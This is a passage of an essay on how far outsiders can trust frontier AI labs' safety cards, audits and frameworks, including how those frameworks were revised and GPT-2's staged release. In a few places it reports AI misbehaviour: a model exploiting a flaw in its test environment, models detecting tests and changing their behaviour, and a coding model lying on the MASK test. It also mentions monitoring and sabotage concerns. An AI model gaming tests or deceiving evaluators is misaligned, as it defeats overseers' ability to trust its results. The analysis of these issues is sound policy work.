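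*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts independently rated most of the tests, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies' safety teams could object. One OpenAI test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. No company gave an example question, fully described how its testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or said concretely what would prove its conclusions wrong.

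Some of these omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its older model o1, which suggested that OpenAI had made no progress in a dangerous field. OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so there is no reason to think OpenAI chose the easier version to hide an advance. But a reader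 who relied on OpenAI's results would still have underestimated o3, even though the results were accurate.

In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) read eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from a test result, through a threshold and a safeguard, to the decision to release the model. Samadi judged Meta's report on Muse Spark, a 2026 model, favourably because Meta estimated the risk before and after adding safeguards. Google spread its case for Gemini 3 Pro over a short card, a framework report and a supplement on methods, so someone who read only the card would miss most of the argument. These are the judgements of one independent researcher, who did not score the documents or have a second person assess them.

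Samadi also warns that a very thorough document can inspire confidence before readers understand the tests' limits. A card's length can mislead too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 122 pages in Anthropic's card for Claude 4, of which two covered evaluations by outsiders.

### Who can confirm a claim

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential claims are usually the hardest to check. Outsiders can often repeat a test of general knowledge because its creators have released the questions. But when a developer concludes that a model poses little risk to critical infrastructure, outsiders may have no method to examine. The researchers are arguing for stricter rules at a leading AI conference, and they illustrate the pattern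 without measuring how common it is.

In its 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic claims record scores on several outside benchmarks. Where the questions are public, anyone with access to the model can rerun them and see whether the score is roughly right. But rerunning a test doesn't show whether the model had already seen the answers in training. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

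Other claims depend on an outside evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card on the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of monitorability, meaning how well people can detect misconduct by monitoring the model. Readers don't have to take OpenAI's word alone, and the institute could object publicly if OpenAI misreported its work. But readers still have to assume that the institute had enough time and access.

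Outsiders often have to trust the developer on the claims that matter most for release. For example, Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 had reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons but not the higher. Outsiders cannot repeat the most sensitive tests behind that judgement because the questions are dangerous and Anthropic has good reason to keep them secret. They also cannot see how Anthropic's staff weighed the results.

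Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a compromise for conference papers. Authors would publish their test materials where that is safe, and otherwise show them to reviewers in confidence. If even confidential review were too dangerous, they could describe the result but not use it to argue that a model falls below a danger threshold. Under the same rule, a laboratory that let no outsiders examine its weapons tests could not cite them to justify a release.

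Companies can make some tests easier to repeat without revealing secrets. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic ran one evaluation on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents for this purpose. But they point out that Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, even though outside bodies had evaluated the model. They regard that release as an example of the most cooperative disclosure currently available.

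### Admissions that double as advertisements

When outsiders cannot check a claim, they may still consider the company's motive for making it. People generally trust a statement more when it hurts the person making it. On this argument, readers should believe Anthropic's report that Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment, because a company gains nothing by inventing misbehaviour. Wan and colleagues offer some support, observing that companies often publish capability results to improve sales, while reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits.

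The usual reply is that some misbehaviour is impressive, since security teams pay for skill at finding such flaws. By reporting that Muse Spark's knowledge of chemistry and biology had probably reached its high-risk category before safeguards were applied, Meta also told pharmaceutical companies that the model knew a great deal about both subjects. Such statements may be true, but a company that wanted only to boast would also have reason to make them.

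One way to tell admissions that hurt a lab from those that advertise its model is to ask whether a rival's sales team would repeat them. A rival would tell customers that Claude's filters are easy to get past, but would be unlikely to warn them that Claude is very good at finding software flaws. By this test, OpenAI made a damaging admission in 2023 when, as Samadi recounts, it wrote in the GPT-4 card that its safeguards were limited and in some cases brittle.

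Anthropic took a similar risk when it let David Rein of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, attack part of its internal system for monitoring AI agents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that he found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. Companies could supply more evidence of this kind. In the 2025 Index, four times as many companies published capability scores as published evidence on their safeguards.

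A company may have little to lose by publishing an unflattering admission. It may already have fixed the flaw, expect users to find it soon, or want a written warning to point to in court. OpenAI cautioned in its card for o1 that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk, since better prompting or further training might reveal more ability. That was good scientific practice, but it would also make OpenAI harder to blame if the model later did something worse.

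Admissions that a model can tell when someone is testing it are harder to classify. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that models distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Such an admission makes a model sound clever, but it also casts doubt on every reassuring result in the same card. A developer interested only in publicity could show off the model's intelligence in some other way, so the admission is fairly good evidence of candour. Candour doesn't necessarily mean concern about risk, since researchers may be free to publish an awkward finding at a company whose executives would never delay a launch because of it.

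### Late and missing cards

Outsiders can't make any of these comparisons when a company publishes nothing. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a card, saying that the release was experimental and that documentation would come with general availability. It published a short card in April, and the fuller report that Reed and colleagues examined is dated June 27. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

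Both explanations relied on labels the companies chose themselves. The public could use an "experimental" Gemini much as it would use a finished product, so the label delayed the documentation but not the public's exposure to risk. OpenAI had a better case, because a model weaker than one the company has already tested may add little danger. But without a card, outsiders had less evidence to judge whether GPT-4.1 was such a model.

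xAI's record is worse but has improved. The company earned no points for Grok 3 on the Index's questions about risks or about safeguards built into the model. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a card until August. By the end of that year, Mamirov and colleagues had described documentation for Grok 4.1 that discussed at length refusals, resistance to attack and knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

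A safety card published after a model's launch shows that the company did not treat informing the public as a condition of launch. It doesn't show that the company skipped its tests. Staff may have finished them on time and been slow to write them up, or the company may have thought the results too unremarkable to publish quickly.

Even a card published at launch comes too late to help outsiders prevent any harm a model might do inside the lab before then, such as sabotaging research or stealing data. Labs increasingly use their own models to write code, generate training data and run research before anyone outside has access. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely inside the company during the later stages of the model's development.

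### When the law requires disclosure

Several governments now require parts of this reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and all of them must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The requirements for the report are lighter for developers that make less than $500 million (analysis for the California State Assembly, 2025).

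In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to prepare a report on each of their most powerful models that describes how they have used it, including to develop other models. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires safety reporting, takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with international rules, finds that most of them require companies to do the same things: write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess dangerous capabilities and take measures to reduce the risk.

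Once every company must publish a safety card, having one no longer shows which companies are worried about risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The deadlines are a likelier explanation than all five becoming more worried at once. A company can still distinguish itself by publishing what no law requires, such as tests that its safeguards failed.

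A legal duty to publish can make the contents more believable, even though it makes the act of publishing less informative. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is little money for a frontier laboratory. If a false statement would bring in $50 million of extra sales and the company had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, and lying would still be profitable. Lawsuits and lost customers would probably cost the company more than the fine, and angry shareholders might too, especially if it were about to list on the stock market. The law also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an invented test score would be much easier to punish than an optimistic judgement about a weapons threshold.

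If the state can fine a laboratory for breaking its own framework, the laboratory also has a reason to write a vague one. The Future of Life Institute found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. Companies wrote vague frameworks before these laws too, so the laws may not be the cause.

Some of the most useful disclosures never reach the public. SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the law nor the European code specifies what developers should publish about such use. A warning sent only to a regulator is better evidence of concern than the same warning in a press release, because it brings the developer no publicity, but only the regulator sees it.

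### What an audit can establish

Auditors may be able to check evidence that has to stay secret. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best of existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
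| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust while examining the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit at AAL-1 could confirm that a developer reported its model's scores accurately, but it could not rule out that managers had hidden a more dangerous model or withheld a damaging memo. Finding out what a laboratory privately believes would require an audit closer to AAL-4, with access to records of its decisions and interviews with its staff.

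Some recent work goes beyond testing a single model. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents and answered questions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on METR's website in November and is cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). These reviews resemble what Brundage and colleagues want from AAL-2 in that they examine the company as well as the model.

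An audit's terms matter as much as its depth. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. Audit findings would also lapse when the facts behind them changed, since a model may gain new tools and have weaker filters within months of passing.

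## Whether laboratories keep the promises behind the documents

An auditor who checks a laboratory against its own safety framework has to use the current version, which the laboratory may have rewritten since the last audit. The framework's promises constrain the laboratory only if it loses something by breaking or rewriting them.

Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until certain safeguards are ready, and an early release would bring in 20. If it would lose 30 in trust by breaking the promise, it waits. If it can delete the promise first and lose only 5, it does so, releases the model and ends up 15 ahead. A company that cares nothing about risk can foresee this when it makes the promise, so it can promise as much as a careful one.

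Promises are better evidence when a company made real sacrifices to keep them. Suppose concerned laboratories keep 90% of the promises that require such sacrifices and unconcerned ones keep 60%. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a laboratory keep three of these promises should be 77% confident that it is concerned. If the laboratory then breaks one, the observer's confidence should fall to 46%, so a single breach outweighs three kept promises. A company with a good record also has more to lose by breaking a promise, because people who trust its word can stop doing so.

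### If-then commitments

Many of the promises in safety frameworks are conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, described them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready. His main example is a model that could walk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not meet these conditions should not even store the model.

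By 2024 three laboratories had published frameworks of this kind. OpenAI said it would not deploy a model that its staff still rated "high" risk after adding safeguards, or continue developing one they still rated "critical". Anthropic promised to pause as needed. Google DeepMind kept more discretion, because it would decide case by case which safeguards a dangerous model required.

Karnofsky considered it an advantage that people who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can accept the same commitment, since the sceptics expect to do little more than testing. This is a drawback for outsiders trying to learn what a laboratory believes, because signing demands little of a company whether or not it is concerned. Outsiders can only start to tell concerned companies from unconcerned ones when a model approaches the threshold and the safeguards become expensive.

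### What companies could show for their White House pledges

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for danger, protect model weights and report models' limitations. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed 75.6% of the time and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

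The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit 17%.) The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The highest average, 92.2% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is partly an artefact of giving full marks to companies that made no such models.

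These scores measure public evidence of compliance, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its score. The researchers used only what the companies had published, and a zero means that they found no adequate documentation. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. A score may also overstate a company's conduct. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed what the companies did. The White House set up no system for monitoring compliance, so a company that ignored its pledges ran little risk of exposure.

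### How frameworks change between versions

A company that cannot meet a commitment may change it instead. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' frameworks and examined how much of each revision a reader could learn from the developer's own account. Seven of the developers had published more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI.

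Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. He matched each commitment in the older version to its counterpart in the newer one and identified new commitments, for 710 cases in all. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Then he checked the company's changelog, announcement or marked-up text. He classed a change as announced if a reader could learn from that account alone that the commitment had changed and in which direction. He classed it as partly announced if the account identified only the commitment or its general type, and as silent if it identified neither.

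Companies had published an account of eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes. Companies clearly announced 140 of them, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. A reader of these accounts therefore could not fully identify 64% of the changes, and could not identify even the type of 30%. Zhu found no account of the other four revisions, which were all xAI's.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
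|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
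| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 6 |

Across all 12 revisions, companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 commitments and strengthened 76. Some of the changes were small and easy to miss. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. It removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling research and government access by outsiders, and did not mention this in its 12-item changelog. Meta, by contrast, stated plainly that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But it had earlier replaced its first framework with an altered file under the same version number. The new file no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

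The 75% figure for weakenings leaves out 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes. The evidence that companies hide bad news is also weaker than it first looks, because they tended to be vague about weakenings more than silent about them. They failed to announce 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings, but they said nothing at all about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings.

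The coding has limits too. Claude models made the first pass and ran the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study. Two further Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but agreement on whether a company had announced them fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The share of changes coded as wholly silent was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and 30% afterwards, so it depends heavily on how a coder judges those cases. The 64% figure was steadier, although it falls to 49% if one counts changed sections instead of individual commitments. Zhu infers nothing about motive, and a company can weaken a written promise without changing what it does.

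### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic kept a promise that had become expensive when it activated the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy for Claude Opus 4. All its earlier models had needed only the second level. ASL-3 is meant to stop capable criminals and terrorists from misusing the model or stealing its weights. The company wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model required these safeguards.

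Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards whenever the company could not establish that a model was well below the threshold, so in applying them it kept its promise rather than going beyond it. It had also begun preparing the safeguards before it had to. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it expected that models in the near future might need them.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. According to his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026), the safeguards required engineers to build filters into Anthropic's products to block weapons requests, and to keep those filters cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something very like the policy, though he is unsure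 it was worth all the effort. He is not a neutral witness, but his account bears directly on motive because it addresses what the company would have done without the promise.

Critics were less impressed, and one forum post from the time of the launch was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Karnofsky's account also gives a reason to doubt the security half of ASL-3: people inside the company read the promise in two ways, which makes it easier to keep. Some thought it meant that even skilled employees with authorised access could not steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without one of its main new security measures.

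### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It would make the adjustment only if it first confirmed that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and stayed more protective than the other developer.

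OpenAI listed the clause in its changelog, so Zhu counts it as an announced weakening. The objection is that the least careful competitor can now trigger a reduction in OpenAI's safeguards, and that OpenAI decides whether its own conditions are met. If several companies adopt such clauses, one reckless release can lower the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind added a provision in September 2025 that lets it take competitors' risks into account, and Anthropic already had a similar clause. OpenAI's conditions would let its safeguards fall only part of the way towards a rival's, but a promise with this exception is still weaker evidence of how much business the company would give up for safety.

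Companies can also weaken a rule by interpreting it narrowly. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, draws on tracking by the Midas Project, an advocacy group that monitors AI companies' policies. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity. The release lacked some of the safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself that critics thought OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside reviewers, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found no ambiguity.

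The clearest breach on Gallagher's list is xAI's. In August 2025 the company said it would not deploy a model that lied at least half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. In June 2026, according to Zhu, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk and published no account of the change.

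### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped its pledge to stop developing or deploying models if it could not make them safe enough. It now promises to delay only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. More demanding protections, such as security against theft by governments, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and added a roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

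Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. It could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

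Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old policy put staff under great pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could force a ruinous delay. He says he doesn't believe they made unreasonable judgements as a result. He also rejects the idea that the policy was ever meant to bind Anthropic absolutely, but accepts that the company was responsible for giving that impression.

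The pledge had been weakening for some time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, show that its escape clause at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the clause in the policy's second version, from October 2024, to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Zhu found that the same revision replaced a general commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and that Anthropic did not mention this in its changelog. Some specific commitments to pause survived until 2026, but anyone who thought in 2025 that Anthropic had firmly bound itself was overestimating what the policy promised.

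Gallagher sees the 2026 change as fulfilling a prediction that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made in July 2024. They argued that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the cost. Gallagher also objects that Anthropic had written a separate, less detailed document to comply with California's law, so its most detailed promises were never legally binding.

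Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, were also critical at first but came to support the change. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the pledge and then used the escape clause, or dropped the pledge openly, and they prefer the last option. They had never thought a pause likely, but they acknowledge that dropping the pledge has a drawback, because an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas a report that admits to high risk while justifying a release will not provoke the same reaction.

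### Learning or loosening

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than assume it is a betrayal. He argues that rigid promises about a fast-moving technology can commit a company to the wrong safeguards, and that companies will promise less in future if they expect punishment for every correction. His argument is reasonable for someone who can see the company's tests and costs, but outsiders mostly can't. A presumption against loosening promises is one of the few ways they can make those promises harder to abandon.

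The timing of the 2026 revision supports the critics. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and that he knew of no plausible way to build the required protections by then without something close to a pause, possibly for years. Anthropic therefore removed the constraint because it expected to be limited by it. But the company could still have been learning in good faith, since companies often discover how difficult a safeguard is to build only when they try. A laboratory that sincerely feared AI, and believed that pausing alone would put less careful rivals ahead, would have wanted the same change.

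The direction of revisions is more informative. If companies were only correcting early mistakes, they should have found some of their first promises too lax and others too strict. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision fits this pattern, with ten commitments strengthened and six weakened. But OpenAI's 2025 revision strengthened two and weakened 30, and Anthropic's 2026 revision strengthened four and weakened 56. Anthropic's 26 additions only partly compensate, because a duty to report on a danger is much less burdensome than a duty to stop.

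A lab can also be more open about some changes in a revision than about others. Anthropic explained the removal of its pause pledge at length, which suggests it was not trying to hide it. But it did not clearly announce 58 of the 86 material changes in the same document. One of those 58 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published redlines (marked-up copies that show every edit) for five other revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

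The 2026 revision is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic worries about risk, since a worried company and an indifferent one could both have made it. It is stronger evidence about the value of Anthropic's remaining promises, and of similar promises elsewhere, because it shows that a laboratory can drop a central commitment and keep operating at the frontier. A company can also stop without a pledge, as OpenAI's training pauses later in 2026 showed, and a pause can be good evidence of concern whether or not the company had promised it.

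Laws could make commitments harder to revise. California already requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, and signatories to the European code must provide a changelog. Zhu points out that a company can satisfy both with a general explanation. He proposes that developers list every commitment they change and say whether it became stronger or weaker. That would reveal commitments weakened without announcement but not prevent the weakening. Gallagher would have independent bodies under government supervision do the drafting instead of the companies, much as American companies do not write the accounting rules that auditors apply to them. Anthropic reasons that it cannot keep strict promises its rivals have not made. Williams and Freund argue that, if so, it should press harder for rules that bind every laboratory.

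## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 is a text generator that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a mostly coherent news story. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 and released a version about 8% of the full size, but it withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. Other researchers knew how to build such a model, and no rule required OpenAI's rivals to withhold theirs.

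### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding the full GPT-2 model. The company feared people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called its decision an experiment and added, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model. It claimed only that withholding GPT-2 would limit how many organisations did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

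The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from headlines about GPT-2, such as *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), which The Independent ran the day after the announcement. The announcement itself does not use the phrase. The headlines turned a hedged precaution into a firm verdict, though the paraphrase is understandable, since a laboratory that withholds a model over misuse must think the risk outweighs the benefit for the moment. People who later mocked OpenAI were often responding to the headlines rather than to what OpenAI had written.

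In the February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in an update in May. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its later report, describes the February decision as the first step of a staged process, but OpenAI first committed publicly in May to the plan it eventually completed.

The four versions differed in their number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

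| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | The risk was substantially lower than for the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Monitoring had found useful applications but no attempts at misuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

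### What the partner studies found

OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions of GPT-2. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed news articles written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples, as a disinformation team probably would. In a later Cornell survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version.

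Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed that it could produce propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Researchers at the University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and those at the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect its output.

OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated in August that a usable system might need accuracy of 99.9% or more. If 10 of every 1,000 comments on a website are machine-written, a detector that classifies both kinds correctly about 95% of the time would catch nine or ten of them. It would also flag about 50 comments written by people, so roughly five in six of the comments it flagged would be false positives.

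These findings gave OpenAI reasons for caution as well as for release. In August it said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a partner's findings, could change its plan to publish the full model. It never said how bad the findings would have to be, so outsiders can't tell whether any realistic result would have stopped the release.

### Reasoning inside the company

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, gives the fullest account of the decision. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled people telling him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, he used it to generate fake news about Brexit and Miley Cyrus shoplifting. When he posted samples for his colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, he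 thought his colleagues became much more worried. His account suggests that some staff feared misuse before OpenAI had an announcement to promote, although he was recalling events at his own company a year or more later.

He also gave reasons that had less to do with GPT-2 itself. He said withholding it was partly "a symbolic thing", because OpenAI wanted to challenge the habit of publishing every model, and to do so before the habit became dangerous. In January 2019 Google researchers had written that a related design might generate "realistic, long articles". Cameron expected Google to publish its work in the usual way, and thought OpenAI should "try and frame this" first.

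Someone could therefore have thought GPT-2 was fairly harmless and still have withheld it out of sincere concern about its successors. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told Shevlane that he hadn't expected much direct harm from releasing the model but supported the delay because it might establish a norm of caution.

### The charge of hype

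Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that many academics who worked on language software thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, thought GPT-2 was important. Although it was mainly a larger version of earlier work, it had astonished every layperson he had spoken to, and he argued that showing something is possible can matter more than inventing a new method.

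Howard set out to make the case for release, though people sometimes count him among the defenders of OpenAI's decision. He estimated that anyone with about $100,000 could train a copy, a sum that would exclude small organisations trying to build defences but not a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign. But he liked the idea of giving a few months' warning, as security researchers do when they report a software flaw before publishing the details. His conclusion on whether OpenAI should release the model was "Frankly, I don't know."

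Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI more firmly in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He expected a copy to appear online within months, but thought the delay would give lawmakers some time to respond. He also considered publicity part of the purpose, arguing under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype" that refusing to release a model makes a stronger impression than announcing a delay.

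In *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Lowe explained the suspicion in more detail. News outlets like stories about dangerous AI, which could raise the perceived value of OpenAI's safety work and bring in donations. OpenAI had also courted journalists by giving them access to the model. Lowe, a former intern at the company, wrote that outsiders could not know its main motive. He believed its stated reasons partly because he knew many of the people involved, but readers who don't know them can't rely much on that.

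OpenAI gave reporters access to GPT-2, which shows that it wanted coverage. BetaNews' *Fake news* mentions that the Guardian tried the system, and Shevlane found that OpenAI had briefed a handful of reporters before the announcement. Some researchers were angry that journalists had seen the model first. But OpenAI would have needed coverage as much to prepare governments and the public for machine-written propaganda as to attract investors.

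Other companies later withheld language models with much less publicity. In January 2020, for example, Google described a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters but did not release it. Such decisions are less likely to be bids for attention, although Cameron thought fear of bad press had influenced at least one company, the chip maker NVIDIA. If OpenAI wanted to change how the whole field published research, keeping quiet would have defeated its purpose. OpenAI could have reduced the suspicion by briefing researchers at the same time as reporters.

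### The cost to researchers and to OpenAI

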